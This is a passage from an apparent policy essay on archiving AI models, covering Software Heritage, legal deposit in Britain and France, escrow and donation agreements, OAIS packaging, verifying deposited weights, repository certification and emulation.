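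In June 2025 Software Heritage set up a new advisory board to prepare for independence. The board is to help it find a legal structure and a lasting source of income, build a team that can operate without Inria, a French public institute, and strengthen its partnerships abroad. The fourteen members come from Europe, the Americas and Asia. They include people from Amazon, the Eclipse Foundation and Cornell University, and four are affiliated with Inria. The plan is sensible but comes ten years into the project. Until Software Heritage carries it out, a change of policy at Inria could still seriously harm the archive.

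The mirrors offer some protection against that. A mirror is a complete copy of the archive that another institution runs independently, under an agreement with Software Heritage. Under Software Heritage's *Ethical Charter for Mirrors*, hosts share problems with the rest of the network and keep their systems compatible with the original. ENEA, an Italian public research agency, began work on the first mirror in 2019 and opened it in Bologna in December 2023. GRNET, which runs Greece's research network, opened the second in September 2025. A German university was preparing another at the end of 2025, and news of an expansion to Spain appears alongside Software Heritage's *Roberto Di Cosmo on software sovereignty*. These four countries have separate governments, but all are in the European Union, so a change in EU law could affect every copy.

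### Conditions for training language models

A large, clean collection of code is also valuable to companies that train AI models. In October 2023 Software Heritage published three conditions for training models on its archive. Developers must release the resulting model under a suitable open licence, with the documentation and tools needed to use it. They must identify the training data precisely, for example by publishing a list of SWHIDs. Where possible, programmers should have a way to exclude their code before training begins.

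The best-known model trained in this way is StarCoder2, which Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow released in February 2024. Its developers used a subset of the archive's GitHub repositories, with duplicates removed. Software Heritage has since started CodeCommons, a two-year project with French and Italian academic partners, funded by the French government's France 2030 investment programme. According to Software Heritage, the aim is to bring together code, documentation and information about the code so that developers can build smaller, more effective training datasets. A planned service would let them request, for example, all the Python code under certain licences with no known vulnerabilities. Inria Chile's *Software preservation, open science, responsible AI* emphasises the benefit to research teams in developing countries, which could select the data they need instead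 of processing everything.

These conditions give Software Heritage only limited influence, because a company that wants to keep its model closed can collect much of the same code directly from GitHub. The archive's bargaining power comes from organising and identifying the code, and from holding copies of code that has disappeared elsewhere. Still, it is a useful example of an archive that is committed to openness but puts conditions on bulk use. It also restricts access to the full database and stores personal data that it does not distribute, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance.

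### Which parts would suit closed models

Identifiers are the easiest part of Software Heritage's system to reuse for AI models. A hash can be computed for any file, so a developer could publish the hash of a closed model's weights without revealing them, and an archive could later confirm it had received the same files.

Mirroring would also be technically feasible for a model archive. Two petabytes is the size of 1,000 models with a trillion parameters each, so ENEA and GRNET already keep collections as large as a model archive is likely to need for some time. The difficulty is security, because each extra copy of a dangerous model's weights makes loss less likely but gives thieves another target. Morane Gruenpeter, who directs Software Heritage's work with research institutions, illustrated the case for mirrors with Thomas Jefferson's remark that records are best saved by "such a multiplication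 of copies" and not by "vaults and locks". That is right for public code, but an archive of dangerous models would need to limit the number of copies and lock up each one.

A neutral host would be as useful for models as it is for code, because a developer is unlikely to give its weights to a competitor. But neutrality is hard to establish. Inria calls the archive neutral, yet in the same announcement its chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, calls it critical infrastructure for "our digital sovereignty". Di Cosmo speaks instead of strategic autonomy for everyone. This difference matters little when every country can download the code, but it would matter a great deal to an American or Chinese company asked to deposit a secret model, and to that company's government.

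The crawler, which brings in most of the collection, could not obtain closed models because their weights are never on a public server. It could be adapted for open-weight models, but a standard Git loader would not be enough. A Hugging Face repository usually contains a short pointer in place of each large weight file, so the loader would have to follow the pointer and fetch the file from separate storage.

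The two slower routes, deposit by a partner and acquisition by hand, are better precedents for closed models. They are a small part of Software Heritage's work, and they work because the people involved want their code to survive and be read. Researchers who deposit software through HAL get a permanent reference that others can cite. A company with a closed model has little comparable reason to deposit it and several reasons not to, including the risk of theft.

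Storing each file of model weights once would save little space. Two teams that train models separately end up with different numbers throughout their weight files. Even two versions of one model can differ in almost every file if the developer has continued training all the weights. As with test.txt, if one byte changes in a 2-terabyte file of weights, an archive that compares whole files has to store another 2 terabytes. The method would still help with exact copies, and with small add-on files that adjust a model without changing its original weights. Compression would not make up the difference. Software Heritage's researchers compressed the source code in five major languages from 78 terabytes to 3, but code is highly repetitive and weights are not.

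Open access by default is the hardest part of Software Heritage for an archive of AI models to reuse. Anyone can browse Software Heritage and download code from it, and its value to science depends on that. It has already encountered a mild form of the problem that dangerous models would pose, since it may still hold passwords that programmers published by mistake and later removed. A programmer can make a leaked password harmless by changing it, but a developer can't do the same for a dangerous model once somebody has downloaded the weights.

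## How an archive could obtain closed models: legal deposit, donation and escrow

No crawler can copy a closed model, so an archive could get one only if the developer handed it over. A government could require this through legal deposit, the duty to give a designated library a copy of each published work. A developer could also donate the model or place it in escrow.

### Does British law reach a closed model?

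In the United Kingdom, the *Legal Deposit Libraries Act 2003* requires anyone who publishes a work to deliver a copy, at their own expense, to the libraries entitled to it. *The Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013* set the rules for digital works. Six libraries can each request any online work. If the publisher and the library have agreed on a delivery method, the publisher has a month to comply. Otherwise the library uses a web harvester, a program that requests pages from the publisher's server, and the server's automatic reply counts as delivery. After a month's notice, the harvester can also request works behind a login page.

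Whether this covers a model like Claude depends on whether its developer has published it. In the 2003 Act, publication includes making a work available to the public "by means of an electronic retrieval system". On the more natural reading, Anthropic has published a service but not the weights, because Claude's users receive text that the model computes and never retrieve any of the weights. A library could argue that people use a closed model over the internet much as they use an online database that they can't download, but database users do retrieve parts of the database.

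The delivery rules also fit closed models badly. A harvester that visits ChatGPT's website will collect the web page but not the model behind it. Under the 2013 regulations, publishers must sometimes supply any computer program needed to access a work, and a library might claim that the model is such a program. However, this duty applies only to works published offline, such as on disc, and to online works delivered by agreement, so the developer of an online model could avoid it by declining to make an agreement.

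Ministers can choose which published works the duty covers, but they can't change what "published" means, so Parliament would probably have to amend the Act. New regulations also can't apply to works published before the regulations were made. If the same rule applied to models, the duty wouldn't cover GPT-4 or any other model already released.

An online work counts as published in the UK if its publisher does any part of creating or publishing it there, unless only people abroad can access it. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so many of their models might qualify.

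Enforcement would be harder. A library can ask a court to order delivery, but the court may instead make the publisher pay up to the cost of making good the failure to deliver. For a missing book, that is roughly the price of another copy, but nobody sells copies of a closed model. Parliament would also have to reconsider whether all six libraries, one of which is in Dublin, should be entitled to a copy, given the added risk of theft.

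### France and other European countries

France has required the deposit of some AI products since 1992. The law of 20 June 1992, in the English text published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers software packages, databases, "expert systems and other artificial intelligence products". Expert systems were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Publishers and importers who deliberately failed to deposit these products faced fines of 10,000 to 500,000 francs, or about €1,500 to €76,000. France's national library, the BnF, has a form for such deposits, the *Déclaration de dépôt légal*. But the 1992 rule applies only to products distributed on a physical medium, so it does not cover closed models, which are not distributed that way.

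The French Senate had wanted to go further, voting in April 1992 to require deposit of the source code of software and AI products made in France as well. Carat (1992), the rapporteur for its culture committee, explained in *Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif au dépôt légal* that the library's computers would soon be obsolete and that source code was the only assurance that anyone could still read the programs in fifty years.

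The National Assembly removed the requirement in May. Its rapporteur, Janine Ecochard, argued that it would make leaks and piracy easier, and that most distributors didn't have the source code anyway. She added that legal deposit covers what the public receives, and that if the state could demand source code, it might one day ask writers for their drafts. Carat replied that the bill already protected legal secrets, and that readers would not be able to consult the code until its copyright expired after fifty years. He still thought the fears were unfounded but agreed that the rule would be difficult to apply, and his committee accepted its removal.

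A closed model's weights are much like that source code, since the public never receives them but nobody can revive the product without them.

France extended legal deposit to the web in 2006. By 2025 its national library, the BnF, had collected more than 50 billion web addresses (2.3 petabytes), according to *Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025), a collection of papers from the Conference of European National Librarians. Web crawlers missed many e-books, apps and programs, so a 2021 law extended legal deposit to all digital documents and requires publishers to supply a version without copy protection.

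The government has been slow to put that law into effect. The BnF expected the necessary decree by 2025, but CNIG, France's council for geographic information, later said to expect it in the second half of 2026. The culture ministry has also decided to apply the law only to publishers and producers established in France. If the law reaches AI models at all, it might cover those of the Paris company Mistral, but not OpenAI's. The BnF must keep deposited documents available for consultation with no time limit (BnF, 2025), so if it took in a large model, it would need the chips to run it.

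Belgium's royal library has proposed a broader definition that would cover all current and future forms of digital publication, including those that involve "complex computational means". The definition might cover an AI model, although the library's other examples are e-books, websites and social networks.

In Finland, the national library and publishers share a legal duty to preserve Finnish publications, including online material. In CENL's collection, Minna Karvonen warns that libraries can save only a fraction of what appears online and that the short period in which they could keep everything is probably ending. As a partial solution, she suggests building collections around themes or events. A model archive would have almost the opposite problem, because there are few important closed models but each one is hard to obtain.

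Recent work by national libraries has concentrated on the material used to build AI models. *Guide juridique sur l’utilisation des données patrimoniales dans le cadre de l’IA* (Codant, Musitelli and colleagues, 2026), a legal guide from the BnF and France's audiovisual institute, treats deposited works as possible training data. CENL's *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026) announces a survey on how the text collections of Europe's national libraries relate to AI models, and does not mention collecting the models. Norway's national library provides its own language models, so at least one national library already has relevant experience.

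### Fifty pages for the US Copyright Office

In the United States, a developer can register a computer program's copyright without depositing enough of the program to run it. Registration is voluntary, but the owner of an American work generally needs it before suing for infringement. The applicant normally sends the Copyright Office the first and last 25 pages of source code. If the code contains trade secrets, the applicant can black out parts of those pages, as long as most of the code on them stays visible, or send the first and last ten pages in full.

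Fifty pages are enough to identify a program in a dispute, but not to preserve it. At 500 numbers to a page, they would hold 25,000 of the example model's trillion weights, or one in 40 million.

A compulsory American scheme might also be unconstitutional. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not demand physical copies of a small publisher's books without paying for them. Copyright now arises automatically, so the publisher received nothing in return for the copies. If the government required developers to deposit weights, it would probably have to pay them or offer them a real benefit.

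### The donation of AlexNet

AlexNet is a neural network that recognises the contents of photographs. Its success in 2012 persuaded most researchers in the field to adopt neural networks. Alex Krizhevsky, then a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

The Computer History Museum in California took five years to obtain AlexNet's source code. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, the museum's curator, Hsu (2025), recalls asking Krizhevsky about it in 2020. Krizhevsky could not agree on his own because Google owned the rights, having bought the company he had formed with his fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, who was working at Google, put the museum in touch with the right team. David Bieber led that team, according to the University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton’s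 Nobel Prize to be preserved*.

The Computer History Museum released AlexNet's source code on 20 March 2025. In the museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025), Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said the company was delighted to contribute it. Google's staff had to help the museum choose the right version, because AlexNet had gone through many and some of the code online under its name is a later reconstruction from the published paper.

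Hsu describes the release as source code and does not mention the trained weights. Their absence would hardly matter for AlexNet, since anyone with the code and the training images could train a close equivalent on a home computer. But an archive could not recreate a trillion-parameter model from the code alone, so it would need the weights too.

The five years of negotiation also lasted longer than the time between release and retirement for any model in the earlier table. Google was giving away code that was more than twelve years old and had little commercial value left. It had no duty to do so and could have ended the negotiation by refusing.

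A willing developer could move much faster. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will give historians a hard drive with GPT-4 on it. OpenAI could make this a firm commitment by signing a deed of gift, a document that transfers a donor's item to an archive and sets conditions on its use.

### Escrow and bankruptcy

Companies that rely on a supplier's software have used escrow for decades. The supplier, the customer and an escrow agent sign a contract, and the supplier deposits its source code and build instructions with the agent. The agent releases the code to the customer if the supplier becomes insolvent, closes or stops maintaining the product. The supplier usually has a short time to object, and an arbitrator or court settles any dispute. After release, the customer can normally use the code only to keep its own system working.

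A deposit may be incomplete, so agents offer tests at several levels. Names and details vary by agent, but the table gives a typical sequence and an equivalent for AI models.

| Level | Test for software | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List the files and check that they open | Check that all 2 terabytes have arrived and that the hashes match |
| Build | Turn the source code into a working program | Load the weights without errors |
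| Comparison | Compare the result with the customer's version | Compare its answers with those of the developer's live service |
| Full use | Install the program and use it normally | Run standard tests and long conversations |

A developer could deposit the wrong model and still pass an inventory, because the hashes show only that the files have not changed. The comparison would reveal the mistake only while the developer still offers the model.

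Escrow is a poor substitute for an archive because the agent normally returns or destroys the deposit when the contract ends or the customer stops paying. The release conditions are also designed to protect customers' businesses, so they may not be met if, as usually happens, a financially healthy company retires a model and recommends a replacement.

American courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that ends or changes a continuing contract simply because one side has filed for bankruptcy. An escrow release that depends only on such a filing is therefore open to challenge, so a careful drafter will add other conditions, such as a long failure to provide support.

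If a bankrupt supplier abandons a licence for intellectual property, Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets the customer keep its existing rights and use a related escrow agreement, provided it continues to pay royalties. The customer can't make the supplier provide updates. The section covers trade secrets, so model weights should qualify even if copyright doesn't protect them.

These rights belong to licensees, and an archive that is only waiting for a future release might not count as one. When it signs the agreement, the archive should therefore receive a licence to preserve and test the model. A donation also carries some risk, because a bankruptcy trustee can try to recover property that an insolvent company gave away in the two years before it filed. Donations would be safest if developers made them while financially healthy.

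### A sample agreement

The most practical arrangement is probably a donated copy with conditions like those used in escrow. The outline below is for the trillion-parameter model and assumes that the developer gives customers 60 days' notice of retirement, which is Anthropic's minimum.

| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Signing | They sign when the developer releases the model. The developer publishes the hashes of the weights and licenses the archive to preserve and test them. |
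| Date of transfer | The developer delivers the copy within 14 days of announcing retirement, while the service is still running. |
| Contents | The deposit includes the 2 terabytes of weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), the software and settings needed to run the model, 1,000 test questions with recorded answers, and the safety reports. It excludes the training data. |
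| Verification run | The archive runs the copy on 32 H100 chips at a secure site. An independent engineer compares its answers with those of the live service. The developer replaces a faulty deposit before the service ends. |
| Embargo | For three years after the service ends, only staff checking the copy may use it. The developer can extend this by three years at a time if it shows that access would probably cause harm. |
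| Release triggers | The archive may offer controlled access, in which researchers use the model without receiving a copy, when the embargo ends. It may do so earlier if the developer closes and no successor takes over its duties. |
| Return | If the developer loses its own copy, the archive supplies a replacement. |
| Successor custodian | A named institution in another country signs the agreement too. It takes over if the archive closes, loses its funding or fails two security inspections in a row. |
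| Liability | The developer is not responsible for what the archive does with the model. The archive pays for its own security failures, up to an insured limit. |

The embargo follows the 2013 regulations, under which a copyright owner can ask a British library to withhold a digital work from readers for up to three years and then ask again. The library must agree if it has reasonable grounds to think that access would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests.

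The verification run need not be expensive. Using 32 chips for a day would cost about $2,300, assuming $3 an hour for each chip, although a secure site would add to this. The 32 chips have 2,560 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 560 gigabytes for the conversations.

The parties should not expect identical answers, because small differences in how computers round numbers can change a word, and every later word may then change too. They should agree in advance on how far the two sets of scores can differ. The developer should also let the engineer query the live model without the filters and hidden instructions applied to customers' requests, or the test will compare two different systems.

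The date of transfer is a compromise. If the developer collapsed before announcing a retirement, the archive would have only a licence and a list of hashes. Delivering the model on the day of its release would avoid this risk, but few developers would hand over a copy of a product they were still selling.

### Developers' objections

Developers would probably make Ecochard's argument about leaks. A competitor with leaked weights could learn how the model is built, train a cheaper imitation, or study methods that the developer still uses. But sharing a trade secret with someone bound to keep it confidential does not normally end its legal protection, and the embargo gives the secret time to lose its value. The objection is reasonable for a model retired last month but much weaker for one as old as GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

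Theft is a more serious concern. Carat answered the fear of piracy by pointing to the legal limits on what readers could see, but those limits don't stop thieves who aren't readers, such as the criminals who attacked the British Library. An archive should not ask for a closed model until an outside inspector has found the archive's defences at least as good as the developer's. Even then, a second copy adds some risk, and a developer may be right to refuse to hand over the most dangerous models.

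A developer might also fear being sued for breaking a promise to a data supplier or business partner not to share the model, or for harm caused by the archive's copy. The 2003 Act deals with the first risk for publishers, because a delivery it requires does not breach their contracts or infringe copyright. It also protects publishers and libraries from damages for a defamatory statement in a deposited work, unless they knew or should have known about it and failed to act in time. Ministers can extend this protection to other kinds of liability.

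A developer that donates a model gets none of these protections, so one worried about lawsuits has some reason to prefer a legal duty to deposit it. Parliament could also offer the same protections to donors without forcing anyone to deposit a model.

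## Packaging a model for storage and certifying the archive

Once a developer hands over a model, the archive has to arrange the files so that people who never worked for the developer can use them decades later. Archivists have a standard description of this work, the Open Archival Information System (OAIS). The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on data standards, began developing OAIS in the 1990s out of concern for old mission data, with contributions from libraries and archives.

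The International Organization for Standardization published the third and current edition, ISO 14721:2025, as *Space Data System Practices* in March 2025, replacing the 2012 edition. CCSDS issued the same text in December 2024, according to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing documents.

The word "open" refers to how committees wrote the standard, so an archive can require permission for access and still follow it. But the archive must accept responsibility for making its holdings available to somebody, which rules out a vault that nobody may ever use.

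### One deposit, from developer to reader

The standard divides an archive's work into six functions and describes three forms that a deposit takes as it moves through them. The first is the submission package, which the developer of the trillion-parameter model sends after agreeing on its contents with the archive. Size is not an obstacle, because a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry the 2 terabytes in about 27 minutes.

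During ingest, staff receive the package, check that every file has arrived intact, test the model and ask the developer for anything missing. They then build the archival package, which is the version the archive keeps. It contains everything worth keeping from the submission, along with an identifier, a record of who has held the files, and the terms for using them.

Archival storage keeps the copies, checks them and moves them to new disks when the old ones wear out. Data management maintains the catalogue, so that researchers can find out that the archive has the model. Administration runs the archive day to day and negotiates with developers. Preservation planning monitors changes that could make the package unusable, such as the disappearance of a programming language. The 2025 edition adds a "preservation watch" to this function.

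In the sixth function, access, staff respond to a researcher's request by preparing a dissemination package from the archival one. For an open-weight model, this could be a copy of the files. For a closed model, it could be the model's responses to the researcher's questions, with a note of the version and settings that produced them.

### What a stranger needs to know

Each stored weight in the example model is 16 bits, and a reader cannot tell its value from the bits alone. For example, 0011111110000000 means 1 in bfloat16, a two-byte format that developers often use for large models. The same bits mean 1.875 in float16, another common two-byte format, and 16,256 as a whole number.

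Representation information is the OAIS term for whatever a reader needs to interpret the bits. For a model, it includes the number format, the position of each number in the model, and the software that does the calculations. The chain of explanations can continue almost forever, because a file explaining bfloat16 is also a string of bits, in a text format and a language that somebody has to know.

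An archive has to explain only what its readers don't already know, so it must decide who those readers, its "designated community", are. The Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership body for archives and libraries, traces the idea to a meeting in October 1995. A machine-learning engineer in 2026 needs no explanation of the usual software, but a historian in 2060 will probably need one. A model archive could sensibly choose researchers who can program but have never used the AI tools of the 2020s. It would have to add explanations as common knowledge changed.

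CCSDS (2020), the draft of the current edition, requires that readers be able to understand the material without special resources that are not widely available, "including named individuals". The Computer History Museum could not have met this requirement for AlexNet at first, because it needed Google's staff to identify the right version. An archive of closed models should not depend on being able to reach a former employee.

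CCSDS also warns archives not to treat software as a substitute for a clear description, because working software is harder to preserve than information. The package should therefore include a written description of the model's design, precise enough for an engineer to write a new program from it.

### The contents of the archival package

Developers usually split a large model's weights into files called shards. The table assumes 400 shards of 5 gigabytes each.

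| Part | What it is | Why the archive needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 400 shards, 2 terabytes in all | They are the model itself |
| List of hashes | One 64-character SHA-256 hash for each file | To detect damage or tampering |
| Architecture and configuration | The number, size and order of the layers, and the number format | To put each weight in its place |
| Tokenizer | A table that converts text into numbered pieces and back | The wrong table turns the output into nonsense |
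| Chat template | The hidden markers that separate the user's words from the model's | A model trained on one pattern may respond badly to another |
| Inference code | The program that runs the model, and the other software it needs | To reproduce the original calculations |
| Default settings | For example, the degree of randomness in the answers | To match what users experienced |
| System prompts, with dates | Instructions that the developer put before each conversation | They changed the model's behaviour without changing its weights |
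| Safety filters | Separate programs, often small models, that block some requests and answers | To tell a filter's refusal from the model's own |
| Evaluation reports | The developer's and outsiders' test results | To show what people knew at the time |
| Licences and deposit agreement | The terms for keeping and using the model | To settle who may do what |
| History | The date and method of each transfer or change | To show where the files came from |
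| Recorded test | Prompts, with the live model's outputs | To check that this is the right model |

Anthropic's promise to preserve "weights" covers only the first row. The company presumably keeps most of the other items too, at least for a while, but a promise to preserve a usable model would have to include them.

System prompts are easy to overlook. A developer can change them several times while the model's name and weights stay the same, so a historian studying a chatbot's behaviour in a particular month needs that month's prompt. Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its chat apps. An archive would have to ask other developers for theirs while somebody still has them.

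Safety filters are harder to obtain. A developer may use the same filters on its current models, and anyone who stole them could practise getting past them. An archive could reasonably accept the filters later than the weights, or keep them closed for longer. Without them, though, researchers could study the model but not the service the public used.

*An open framework for archival, reproducible, and transparent science* (Dasgupta and Nuyujukian, 2025) recommends a container image for the inference code. This is a file that bundles a program with all its supporting software, including the operating system. A list of the required software is not enough, because the same code with the same components can give different results on another version of the operating system. The archive need not store every open-source component itself, because OAIS allows it to rely on another trusted archive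 for some representation information. For example, the package could point to Software Heritage's copies by their identifiers.

Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) kept thorough records for a much smaller collection, the 50,360 image-classifying neural networks published in *Model Zoos*. Damian Borth, who leads the planned Gen AI Archive in St. Gallen, worked on the collection. The team recorded the training data, settings and random seed (the number that determines the seemingly random choices made in training) for every network. They also saved each network's weights at each stage of training, usually 51 times.

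Most of these networks have fewer than 11,000 weights, so the extra copies take up little space. For the example model, 51 training stages would take up 102 terabytes and need almost 23 hours to transfer. They would help researchers who study how models learn, but also give thieves more to steal. A first archive could reasonably store only the finished model.

### Checking that it is the right model

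The 400 hashes total only 25,600 characters, but the archive can use them to detect a change to any of the 2 trillion bytes. It can recalculate the hashes every year and compare them with the original list. A match provides fixity, the evidence that a stored file has not changed.

As with an escrow deposit, matching hashes do not prove that the developer handed over the right model. Wolfrath and colleagues point out that companies can update a commercial model silently, so the developer may also have served more than one set of weights under the same name. Some providers round the weights to fewer digits to save money, which slightly changes the model's answers.

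Overall test scores are a weak check of a model's identity. Schürholt and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks to recognise items of clothing, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracy averaged 72.7 percent and typically varied by only about one percentage point, but on average two networks gave the same answer on only about 80 percent of the test images. Telling apart models with similar scores therefore requires comparing their individual answers.

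A language model allows a more sensitive comparison because it calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. The table uses invented numbers for the prompt "The capital of Australia is".

| Next word | Live service | Correct copy | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.850 |
| Sydney | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Melbourne | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

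All three would usually answer "Canberra", so a reader comparing the answers would usually see no difference. The probabilities differ by 0.060 for the wrong version and by at most 0.002 for the correct copy, which rounding on different chips could explain.

An engineer records these probabilities from the live service at every position in a fixed set of texts. The archive later feeds the same texts to its copy. Because the texts are fixed, a small rounding difference at one position cannot change the words that follow. The engineer should also run the test twice on the live service to measure how much the probabilities vary when the model has not changed.

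The record would take up only about 32 megabytes for 1,000 texts of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) each. It would contain 4 million probabilities, one for each of the 20 most likely next tokens at every position.

This would also meet a new requirement in OAIS. ISO's *Space Data System Practices* lists "preservation objectives" among the additions since 2012. These are specific, measurable things users should be able to do with the material. One of CCSDS's examples is processing a dataset and comparing the result with one the archive generated when it received the data.

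OpenAI has let programmers see the probabilities of the 20 most likely continuations for some models, including GPT-4o, but Anthropic has not offered this for Claude. An outsider can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, but this is slow. Distinguishing a probability of 0.91 from one of 0.85 with reasonable confidence takes a little over 500 answers from each model for a single prompt. A developer that has agreed to deposit a model should give these probabilities to the archive's engineer.

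The engineer should be independent, because a developer that supplied both the files and the recorded outputs could take both from the wrong model. Trusted timestamps, which Dasgupta and Nuyujukian recommend for research data, would also help here. The engineer sends the record's hash to a timestamping service, which signs it with the date. The signature proves that the record existed before the model's retirement, but not that it came from the live service, so two teams should ideally make recordings.

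Even a perfect match covers only the texts in the test. A dishonest developer could deposit a copy that behaves differently on one rare subject, and a test with 1,000 ordinary prompts would probably not detect it. The test is good for detecting mistakes, which are more likely than fraud.

People can make such a record without waiting for an archive, and outsiders who want a record of GPT-4o must make it before the shutdown in January 2027.

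### What Zenodo and similar repositories accept

Researchers can already deposit open-weight models in general-purpose repositories such as Zenodo, which the physics laboratory CERN runs. Zenodo is free, gives each deposit a DOI and does not let depositors change the files after publication. Dasgupta and Nuyujukian compared it with the alternatives in April 2025 and judged it the best overall choice for research. The table gives the limits they found, which may have changed since, and the largest model that would fit in one deposit at two bytes per parameter.

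| Repository | Limit for one deposit | Largest model | Fixed after publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| figshare | 20 GB | 10 billion parameters | Yes |
| Zenodo | 50 GB, or 200 GB on request | 25 or 100 billion | Yes |
| Dryad | 300 GB | 150 billion | Yes |
| Dataverse | 1 TB, in files of up to 2.5 GB | 500 billion | Yes |
| Internet Archive | No total limit, but about 1,000 files of up to 50 GB | 25 trillion | No |

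Zenodo is therefore a good place to archive the small models that most university teams produce, though hardly any of the satellite-image models in the earlier survey were fully archived. The largest open-weight models are too big for a single deposit. The trillion-parameter example would need ten Zenodo deposits of the larger size, and somebody would have to record how they fit together.

The Internet Archive could take the whole model, but it does not issue DOIs. Depositors can also alter their files later, so a reader would need a list of hashes from somewhere else to check them. Dryad accepts only material that its owner releases without conditions, which excludes models with restrictive licences, such as Meta's Llama. Stanford University's repository accepts files of up to 4 terabytes, but only from people at Stanford.

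None of these repositories checks that a model runs or that the depositor included the tokenizer. Zenodo lets depositors restrict downloads, but CERN built it for sharing research. It would be the wrong place for closed weights that criminals or a foreign government might try to steal.

### What certification examines

A developer that is considering a deposit will want evidence that the archive is competent. Two certification schemes for digital repositories could provide some.

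CoreTrustSeal began in 2017, when two earlier certification schemes for research data merged. A repository applying for the certificate writes a self-assessment against 16 requirements, including funding, staff expertise, legal rights, data quality, storage and security. Reviewers from other repositories read it and ask for more evidence where necessary. The certificate lasts three years. More than a hundred repositories have one, partly because the fee is low, at most a few thousand euros, though staff may spend weeks preparing the application.

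ISO 16363 is much more demanding. It has more than a hundred criteria in three groups, which cover the organisation, its handling of digital objects, and its infrastructure and security. Outside auditors visit the repository to check the evidence. ISO published the second edition, *Space data and information transfer systems* (2025), in March 2025 and has withdrawn the 2012 edition. A companion standard, ISO 16919, sets requirements for the auditors, who ISO says must use the latest version of the criteria.

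Only a few repositories appear to have a full ISO 16363 certificate. The US Government Publishing Office obtained one in 2018 for the website where it publishes federal laws and documents. Cost is probably a major reason so few repositories have one. Two auditors working for ten days at an assumed €1,200 a day each would cost €24,000, and the repository's own staff would have to assemble evidence for every criterion.

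Both schemes mainly examine procedures. An auditor may confirm that the archive recalculates its hashes every year without checking whether the weights belong to the right model. Neither scheme replaces a security test in which specialists try to break in, and a certificate cannot guarantee that a funder will still be paying in two years.

### Certifying an archive that keeps secrets

Secrecy about the holdings would cause the most trouble. Both schemes expect a repository to be open about what it does, and CoreTrustSeal expects users to be able to find the holdings and cite them. A model archive could publish a catalogue that gives each model's name, size, hashes and opening date, but leave out the locations of the copies. Thieves could learn from the catalogue that the archive is worth attacking, but they could probably guess that anyway. If the archive hid its holdings completely, researchers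 wouldn't know what to ask for, and outsiders wouldn't notice if a model disappeared.

Describing the defences is harder, because CoreTrustSeal publishes successful applications. A model archive would have to explain its security in general terms and hope that the reviewers accepted them. Repositories with confidential data have managed this, including the UK Data Archive, which holds personal records that researchers can use only under strict controls. An ISO 16363 auditor can inspect the details in person and sign a confidentiality agreement, so ISO 16363 is probably better for closed models, although it is more expensive.

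An archive of newly retired models would also have few or no readers during the first years of an embargo, so auditors could not see whether readers understand the packages. The archive could instead give an engineer who has never worked for the developer a secure room, the machines and the archival package, and see whether she can start the model and reproduce the recorded probabilities without anyone's help.

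## Keeping an archived model runnable

In 2027 an archive could run a newly deposited model on the same kind of chips its developer used. By 2060 those chips will probably have failed, and manufacturers may no longer make compatible ones. Libraries that hold old computer programs already have this problem, and several use emulation, in which software imitates the old machine.

### How a reader opens an old program

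Libraries could convert old files to modern formats instead, but conversion can change what a reader sees. *Useable Software Forever* (Cochrane, Rechert and colleagues, 2022) describes opening one spreadsheet in two Windows 95 programs. Microsoft Excel displayed a comment that Corel Quattro Pro left out. A WordPerfect document opened in LibreOffice, a much newer program, had "private" tags in its title that were not in the original. Checking a converted file by hand takes about nine minutes, so one person would need almost 19 weeks to check 0.5 percent of a million files. Emulation avoids most of this work because one emulator can run many programs, and each program can open any number of files.

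Olive, a project at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, stores old programs in virtual machines, which are sets of files that hold the contents of an entire computer, including its disk and memory. Suppose a reader chooses Mosaic 1.0, an early web browser for the Apple Macintosh. Her own computer, an ordinary Intel machine, downloads each part of the virtual machine only when she needs it, much as a video service streams a film. Inside the virtual machine, an emulator called Basilisk II translates instructions for the Macintosh's Motorola processor into ones the Intel processor can carry out. The old Macintosh operating system runs on the emulator, and Mosaic runs on that operating system. Satyanarayanan, St. Clair and colleagues report in *Olive* that the speed is acceptable even with both a virtual machine and an emulator, because modern computers are much faster than the original.

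With Emulation as a Service, the emulator runs on a library's server and the reader needs only a web browser. The University of Freiburg developed this system in the bwFLA project, which the German state of Baden-Württemberg funded from 2011 to 2013 (Keitel 2022, *Emulation eines Fachverfahrens*). Too many users can overload the servers. When the digital art organisation Rhizome put one of these emulated computers in an online article, so many people tried it that the service had what its makers called a "short meltdown", according to the Open Planets Foundation.

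Yale University Library built its Emulation-as-a-Service Infrastructure (EaaSI) on the German system so that libraries could share the emulated computers they had set up. EaaSI saves space by storing only what changes from one setup to the next. If a basic emulated computer takes 5 gigabytes, adding a program might take another 150 megabytes and adding a reader's file 1 megabyte.

The Internet Archive runs the emulator in the reader's browser. It says volunteers spent well over a thousand hours converting MAME, an existing emulator of many old machines, into a form that browsers can run. Ten years after the 2013 launch, the collection had passed 250,000 items.

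### Use and funding

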